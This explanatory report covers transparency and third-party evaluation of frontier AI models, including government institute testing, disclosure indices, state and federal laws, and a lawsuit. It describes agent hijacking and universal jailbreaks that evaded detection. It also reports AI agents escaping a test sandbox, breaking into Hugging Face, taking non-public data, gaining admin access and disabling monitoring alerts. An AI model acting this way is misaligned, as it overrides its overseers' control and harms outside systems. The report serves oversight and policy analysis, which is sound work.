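# Transparency and Third-Party Evaluator Access for Frontier AI Models

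## Why outsiders are asked to check frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any company has reached. The companies that train these models, called developers, include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They test a model before release to learn whether it could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, but most of what they learn stays inside the company. Developers share some of this evidence in documents that anyone can read. They also let a few chosen outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, examine a model, or the company's records and staff, more closely. Two of the best-known evaluators are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Another evaluator, METR, is a private nonprofit that studies what AI systems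 can do without human help. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022.

### Evaluation, transparency and access

In an evaluation, researchers give an AI system questions or tasks and analyse what it does. Some evaluations measure a system's capabilities and others look for bad behaviour such as lying, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The article also uses "evaluation" for reviews of a company's safety procedures.

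In 2024, the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their test gives a fair idea of the work. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, published the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which describes four methods. The testers asked the model questions with known answers. They also had it work as an agent, using software tools over many steps to finish a task. Scientific experts watched it operate and judged its strengths and gaps. Finally, the testers red-teamed it, meaning they attacked its safeguards in search of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

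The results depended a good deal on the choice of test. On the American institute's 40 public cybersecurity challenges, the model solved 32.5%, while the best comparison model solved 35%. On the UK institute's 47 challenges, 32 of them private, the model solved 36% of the "apprentice" level tasks, against 29% for the best comparison model. These gaps may be within the margin of error. In biology, the model alone scored well below human experts on most research questions, but it sometimes scored above them when the testers gave it bioinformatics software. Public jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the American institute's attempts. NIST called these results preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources.

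*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures a model, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An outsider's assessment may involve either or both. The paper defines an audit as a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others assurance about them. Its survey of the field at the end of 2025 found plenty of model testing and comparatively little examination of how companies govern risk.

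Transparency lets anyone read and criticise what a developer discloses, but the developer chooses what to include. This applies both to system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, and to risk reports, which are periodic written arguments about how much risk a developer's models and practices pose. Access shows a few people more than the public will see, and everyone else has to rely on their judgement. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, Anthropic had the institutes' findings before release, but the public received only some of them, with nothing from the UK institute on biology.

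Outside testing before release grew out of voluntary commitments rather than law. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged at the White House to allow security testing partly by independent experts, although PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit. That November Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, told the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that only the developers had so far tested new models and that this "must change" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). This was a slight overstatement, since OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the company's support for outside evaluation of unreleased models to GPT-4, which came out that March. The UK government's *Safety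 Testing* (2023) records the summit's agreement that governments and developers would work together on testing before and after deployment, and the UK launched the institute that is now UK AISI. Its American counterpart signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to receive major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Claude test came that autumn, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed in December. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 but continued testing. The arrangements were still voluntary in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July, and in the autumn OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer for weeks or longer. Six companies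 also signed a White House accord that autumn that provides for outside auditors.

### The argument for outside checking

The case for outside checks begins with evidence that only developers hold. Anyone with an account can send a model inputs and read its outputs, which is called black-box access. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had nothing more. Evaluators with only this access can't see under what conditions a company ran its own tests, or whether it softened or left out a bad result. Brundage and colleagues expect private information to matter more over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or give them only to certain customers, and they already withhold details that would help criminals, including parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats. As systems grow more complex, their final output reveals less about how it was produced,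 and a more capable model may deceive its testers or underperform on purpose.

Developers have a stake in how evidence about their models is interpreted. A company that judges its own model too risky to release gives up revenue and market position, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. This can do harm even when everyone is honest, because a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained at a 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker. OpenAI accepts at least the general point and gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for inviting outsiders in.

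Outsiders also bring methods and knowledge that a developer may lack. Government testers know about intelligence analysis and how real attacks are planned, and an evaluator who works with several developers can notice a weakness that they share. Outsiders can also help by criticizing a developer's methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces. Before releasing it, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the computing infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the procedure and results instead. OpenAI changed the final retraining process in response and explained why it did not adopt some of their recommendations.

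However, few people can do this work. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that the academics who remain depend on companies for computing power. Evaluators who rely on a developer's tools, money and former staff are less independent than the case for outside checks requires.

Hospitals and ministries that want to buy AI products cannot test a frontier model themselves, and neither can insurers or most company board members. If someone competent and independent has checked the developer's claims, they and regulators can all rely on the same check when making decisions. Brundage and colleagues also argue that, without checks, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on precautions, so buyers have no way to reward the careful developer.

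This step is more doubtful than the others. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to show that test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. A finding is also of little use to a decision-maker if it never leads to any change, and there is some evidence on whether findings do.

### What the US and UK institutes found at OpenAI in 2025

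ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two security vulnerabilities that OpenAI had not known about. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to.

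At first the flaws looked useless to an attacker because other security measures blocked their use. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. The full chain of exploits worked about 50% of the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

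Accounts differ on who initially thought the flaws could not be exploited. OpenAI writes that CAISI did, while CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* says OpenAI's engineers did. OpenAI's account is first-hand and probably right. If so, the episode is slightly weaker evidence for outside checking, because it does not show outsiders correcting a mistake by insiders.

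The UK institute's work went on for longer. From May to August 2025 it attacked the safeguards that should stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. OpenAI lists what it gave the testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the chain of thought (the written intermediate reasoning) of the models that monitor conversations for safety
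- the option of having particular protections switched off, including the system that bans accounts

The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many harmful requests. They probed the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers probed again, with meetings about once a week. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, and others led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers, the models that screen a system's inputs and outputs. One set of faults was in the product's configuration, which could let malicious content pass in or out without triggering moderation. A test of the model alone would probably have missed those faults.

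According to OpenAI, the UK institute considered the safeguards "substantially strengthened" by the end of testing. Universal attacks were still possible, but they now required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered so many moderation flags that OpenAI would likely have noticed and banned a real attacker during the process.

In similar work with the same two institutes, government testers built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's usual detection missed them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than patching only the one example.

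Every figure comes from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI identified security issues at both companies, and the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the in-depth access, but both refer readers to the companies' posts and give no numbers. OpenAI does not disclose how many attempts lie behind the 50% figure, or how serious each of the dozen or so faults was. The findings were also easy to act on, because the repairs were known and, by the companies' accounts, no launch date was at stake. It is reasonable to conclude that outsiders found real faults and that the developers fixed them. Neither company describes a case in which an outside finding led it to postpone a valuable release, which would be a harder test.

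### Three objections

Publishing a detailed account of a safeguard helps people who want to defeat it, and publishing training methods helps competitors. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues prefer deep access for a few outsiders to publication for everyone. Companies already share secrets under contract with financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers (security specialists who attack a client's systems with its consent). Similar contracts with evaluators would address the objection to publication fairly well, but they are less reassuring about access, because every outsider who can use a model without safeguards is another route by which it could leak. Confidentiality agreements can also keep embarrassing results from the public.

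That possibility feeds a more cynical objection, that an evaluator's name lends credibility to a company it has barely examined. When Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it mentioned testing by the UK institute and by METR. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred from what Anthropic left out that the UK institute had had only the shallowest access, and warned that users with more time might bring out dangerous capabilities that such an evaluator had missed. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require evaluators to get its written approval before they publish. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy, though the clause does not restrict approval to those grounds. The company also says that payment never depends on results. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on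 AI Safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators say that the companies appear to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

The usual reply is that evaluators should state exactly what they examined. METR does this. Its summary on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 explicitly excludes whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals, and discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Brundage and colleagues would go further and assign every audit one of four assurance levels, from those that rely heavily on what the company says to those that can rule out significant deception. The objection still has some force because such labels help careful readers more than people who see only a familiar name in a launch announcement.

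Another objection is that knowing about a risk does not reduce it. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight, and contrasts it with medicines, where companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the US drug regulator. Even a compulsory test can lack consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require developers to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so the requirement would cover only as many models as CAISI had the staff to evaluate on time.

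The 2025 repairs are a partial answer. Neither institute relied on any power to compel them, but they took little work and both sides wanted them. Information alone seems unlikely to be enough when acting on a finding would take a developer months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has come to think so too. Anthropic had backed laws that require transparency, but in June 2026 he called for more in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants mandatory third-party tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency that can block or withdraw a model whose risk is unacceptable.

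### Auditors and bank examiners

Advocates of outside checking rely most heavily on the comparison with financial auditing. Accountants read a company's confidential books and publish an opinion, and investors rely on that opinion without seeing the books. This shows that private firms can routinely handle sensitive material. But audits have also failed, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that depends on their fees would be in that position from the start. Auditors also face an "expectations gap", because the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, when auditors promise less than that. People could easily misread a favourable report on an AI model in the same way.

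The comparison with financial auditing fails in other ways too. Accountants check the books against detailed accounting standards, but the standards for judging a frontier developer are still at an early stage. The accounts for a closed year stay the same, while developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A ledger also can't respond to its auditor, whereas *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in frontier AI, stresses that the AI system being examined can read the check and plan around it.

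Penetration testing is a closer match for what CAISI did, since both are adversarial and end in repairs. According to Freedom to Tinker, Chowdhury thinks this comparison is also limited, because AI systems are probabilistic and the mechanism behind a harmful result is difficult to identify. That makes the fault harder to fix than an ordinary software bug.

The nearest precedent for evaluators who work inside a developer is the resident bank examiner, a government official who works on site at a large bank and sees how it makes decisions as well as what it reports. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) raised the idea of permanently placing some regulators in frontier developers' offices, with independent third parties to complement them.

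An examiner can rely on the law, but an evaluator on a voluntary contract who finds a serious problem at an AI developer can usually point only to the contract and the developer's own promises. *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how US examiners look at banks' use of AI. The framework comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, and creates no new legal duties. Departing from it is not in itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", the formal notice of a deficiency. But banks are already bound by laws on payments, credit decisions and money laundering, and a bank whose AI breaks those laws may be liable whatever the framework advises.

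Even with a statute, the comparison with bank supervision would be imperfect. *Who Can Say No?* notes that a bank supervisor's authority stops at the border, while frontier AI does not, and that no one can recall a model's weights after others have downloaded them. A contract is weaker than a statute because it binds only those who sign it. It is also least effective when the stakes are highest, because a developer that faces a halt to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction. In the interim, the paper proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of providing money, insurance and computing power, though it expects this to bind only developers that are already willing.

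## What developers publish and what the law requires

To judge a frontier developer, an outsider can start with its system cards, any risk reports it publishes, and its safety framework, which sets the company's rules for all its models. Governments now require some of these documents, and a few of their rules also call for outside checks.

### System cards, frameworks and risk reports

A system card describes which dangerous capabilities and bad behaviours the developer tested for, how the model did, and what safeguards it has. It often summarises outside evaluators' work too. Most cards leave out how the developer built the model, and few describe the tests in enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

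OpenAI's system card for o3, a 2025 model, reveals little about training, which is typical. According to the card, OpenAI used "diverse datasets" that included public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gave this description no credit because it didn't make clear how the data was collected. OpenAI earned one point on the first 28 questions in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which concern training data, computing power and the resources that training consumed. It earned the point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

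A safety framework states in advance which capabilities would worry the developer, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. The central part is a set of thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each category of risk it tracks, and each level calls for stronger safeguards. Frameworks tend to be vaguer about how much evidence would show that a model has crossed a threshold. The developer can also rewrite the framework, so it is worth comparing the current version with the one in force when the model came out.

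In a risk report, a developer considers a specific threat, such as a model sabotaging the developer's research, and argues from test results, safeguards and monitoring how likely serious harm is. The report can cover models that staff use inside the company before any release. The developer chooses the threats and the evidence, and may remove sensitive passages from the public version. METR has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, which gives readers a second opinion on that report's argument.

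These documents are most useful when read together. A reader can list the thresholds and promised safeguards in the framework, then look in the system card for a test of each one. The reader can also check whether the developer tested the version it released, whether the safeguards were on or off, and who ran the test. If the card names an outside evaluator, the evaluator's own report is the better source. For comparisons between companies, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) gathers reports on 13 companies in a common format.

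### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best available measure of what companies disclose, uses those 13 reports to score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the company's main model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and with what effects. "Foundation model" is a broader term than "frontier model", and the 13 companies include Midjourney, which makes image generators.

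Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, including those on Anthropic and xAI, from public material. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then sent the results to the companies, whose corrections and additions raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The large American developers were in the middle:

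- Anthropic, 46
- Google, 41
- Amazon, 39
- OpenAI, 35
- Meta, 31

Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to stand out. They also argue that the wide spread shows that disclosure is largely a company's choice. That seems mostly right, although IBM is in an easier position. It sells to businesses that ask for this kind of information, and it puts the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at only about $10 million, so it probably reveals less of commercial value by explaining how it built the model.

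The average was 58 in the previous edition, in May 2024. The two averages are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only 9 stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several of them stricter. But other signs point to a real decline. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, twice as many as in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

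Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning on average 15% of the available points. They averaged 25% on usage data, 26% on computing power and 29% on the model's impact. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four evaluated risks before release and reported the results when the model came out, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot tell whether the test questions were in a model's training data.

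The total score can mislead readers interested in catastrophic risk, because water consumption counts for as much as a risk evaluation. OpenAI scored lower than Google overall, but in the category on risks, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 60% of the points, while Google and Meta each earned 20% and xAI earned none. The Index also rewards disclosure regardless of its content. A company can usually earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids it to release the information.

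### What companies reported about outside testing

Only five of the 13 companies in the Index named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from advanced AI, looked more closely at outside testing by comparing eight developers and their 2025 models, using the companies' documents and survey answers. It found no mention of external safety testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

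OpenAI gave the most detail. For GPT-5 it named nine outside organisations, including METR, the US and UK government institutes and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The longest continuous access any of them had before release was between two and three weeks. Anthropic named the UK institute and Apollo Research, which both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and checked whether it recognised that it was being tested. Google did not name its evaluators. It gave them up to five weeks and switched off the safety filters, but Google staff rated the severity of the model's outputs and wrote the reports.

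xAI reported the longest access, at more than five weeks, and also named nobody. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported working with an academy that answers to China's industry ministry. The survey answers are the companies' own, so where a company does not name the evaluator, nobody can ask the evaluator to confirm them. None of the five reported letting outsiders examine a model's internal workings.

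Timing is another weak point. OpenAI's outside tests finished after its staff had begun using the model widely, whereas xAI and Z.ai said theirs finished before that stage. Early testing loses much of its benefit if the company is already using the model internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's own tests.

The companies also kept considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a review in which the company could remove passages. OpenAI required its approval to publish work done before a model's release, but not independent tests of the released model. It let METR publish a full report on GPT-5 but had the final say over which excerpts from evaluators' reports went into its system cards.

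### Duties to publish and duties to be audited

Most of the binding rules so far mainly require developers to publish information or report to a regulator. A publication requirement leaves the developer in control of the evidence, because it still runs the tests and writes up the results, whereas an audit requirement brings in an outside party.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they must publish | Must they admit outsiders? | Status | Penalty |
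|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where necessary | Under the Code, yes for systemic-risk models, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
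| California SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | No | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | A safety framework and related disclosures | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
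| Federal FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Information about their models | Yes, licensed verifiers | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | A verifier could lose its licence |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Nothing | Yes, but no common auditor | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | None |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, and can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires little public disclosure. Most of the detail goes to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models.

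According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk and to give those evaluators adequate access. That can include access to the values a model computes internally, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant information on training data and earlier test results, along with enough time, computing power and staff. The developer may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission. The standard is broad enough that researchers have since proposed their own definitions of "appropriate access".

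A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. Both exceptions could matter in practice, because new models often resemble their predecessors and there is a shortage of qualified evaluators.

When the Index came out, seven of the companies it scored had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers outside evaluation. Meta and the two Chinese companies had not signed. They must still comply with the Act, but can show compliance in another way. Signatories scored about 11 points higher on the Index than the others. Wan and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the Code, because it appeared partway through their work. One of the Index's leaders was also an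 author of the Code.

**California, New York and Illinois.** California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use, how they protect model weights and how they use third parties. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The legislature dropped an audit requirement from an earlier version of the bill. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain what kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the state some power over what companies choose to publish.

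New York's RAISE Act has a similar design but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027. Developers had to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

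Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, groups it with the California and New York laws. A developer would need to check the statute itself, because this grouping doesn't show that its terms match the other two, especially on audits.

Two California bills from 2025 deal with AI auditors. SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteer, and its original version would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conduct and independence. In their 2025 form, neither bill would require a frontier developer to hire an auditor. The legislature's deadline for passing bills in its two-year session was 31 August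 2026, so either bill is dead unless both chambers had approved it by then.

The **FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925) is a federal bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Its main new element is a requirement that developers be audited. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with requirements that vary by developer size.

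The government would license competing private verifiers and could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work. The bill sets one standard for everyone, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and lets the verifiers choose their testing methods. This favourable account comes from Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the model. Even Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

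OpenAI has endorsed the bill's plan for outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill came from a wider package whose most disputed part would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena reports that federal rules would replace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, among others. Supporters of outside checks would therefore have to give up state laws already enacted to gain a national audit requirement.

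By 17 September the House Energy and Commerce Committee had not held a hearing on the bill. Obernolte hoped for one in November and thought a combined package might reach the floor in December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and a board committee to receive the reports. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended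 ways" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

The agreement's promise of outside assessment is broader than anything in SB 53, but very loose. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The signatories are to work out standards among themselves, and the auditor's reports go to the board, with no promise to publish them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The agreement does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, customers or regulators checking whether a signatory has kept its word have to ask who the auditor is, what it examined and whether anyone outside the company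 can read the result.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit can reveal information that the developer did not choose to publish. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

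The case rests on two general legal claims. The state alleges under California's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also argues that this conduct was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a whole community. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The penalty for each violation is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, so the court orders and the surrender of profits matter much more.

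California's complaint says the state learned from OpenAI of more than 80 occasions when agents escaped the company's control in tests, according to International Business Times UK. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI reported these cases itself, and nobody has confirmed that they were 80 separate cyberattacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

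A system card would be unlikely to include such a count, because it describes one model at its release and most of these events happened in testing. SB 53 would not necessarily have made the count public either. The law requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public-records requests.

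Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, after a coalition of state attorneys general had demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. International Business Times UK does not establish whether the figure of 80 came from the subpoena, or how many of the incidents OpenAI had already disclosed. The suit may therefore have added less to public knowledge than the headlines imply.

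OpenAI denies being secretive. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He described the company's response since July as "extensive and transparent" and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

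Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites the company's disclosure in early October that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a later OpenAI research report which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. But he alleges that the full extent of the violations remains unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

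Wan and colleagues had already suggested that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities partly because admitting risks could lead to lawsuits. Other developers may take this case as a reason to write less down or publish less. A legal duty to disclose would weaken that incentive, since companies could then be penalized for silence too. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

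## Choosing evaluators: competence, independence and money

The White House accord leaves each company to choose its own outside auditor, as developers have usually done under voluntary arrangements. Anyone making or judging that choice needs to know whether the evaluator can do the work and whether it is financially independent enough to report a bad result. Few organisations meet both conditions, because developers have most of the expertise and the money.

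### Government institutes, nonprofits and firms

Government institutes are best suited to risks where some of the relevant knowledge is secret, such as weapons and hacking by hostile states. Taxpayers fund both UK AISI and CAISI, so neither depends on a developer's fees.

However, neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* listed CAISI's formal authorisation among the things Congress could grant in a deal on AI legislation, so CAISI still lacked a firm legal basis at that point. In 2023 the UK government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one in the 2024 budget. Both institutes belong to an international network that has now finished its first guidance on best practice. According to AISI, the guidance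 should support third-party evaluators and make their results easier to compare.

Specialist research groups, most of them nonprofits, are a better choice where methods are still unsettled. METR tests, among other things, whether a model could speed up AI research. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce builds tools for analysing the behaviour of AI agents and assesses the quality of developers' own tests. SecureBio covers biological risks. These groups want to publish, which helps others, but they are small and can't cover every model.

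Commercial firms can grow faster than nonprofits. Irregular tests models' hacking skills, and Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Faculty, an AI company bought by the consultancy Accenture, tests models and safeguards. Accenture has about 799,000 staff and annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could put more people on a project than all the nonprofits together. The drawback is that firms usually sell other things too. Scale, for instance, sells training data to developers whose models it tests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warns that private evaluators like Scale face conflicts of interest, and that their evaluations can be biased even when they act in good faith.

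No certificate exists to show that an evaluator is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialties. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the EU's AI Office held on who should count as a "qualified" evaluator.

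For now, the best guide to an evaluator's competence is its published work on the same risk and the same kind of system. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds many new sources of variation to the results. A good record with chatbots is therefore only modest evidence that a group can assess agents. When no single organisation has all the expertise, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming a consortium.

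### What makes an evaluator independent

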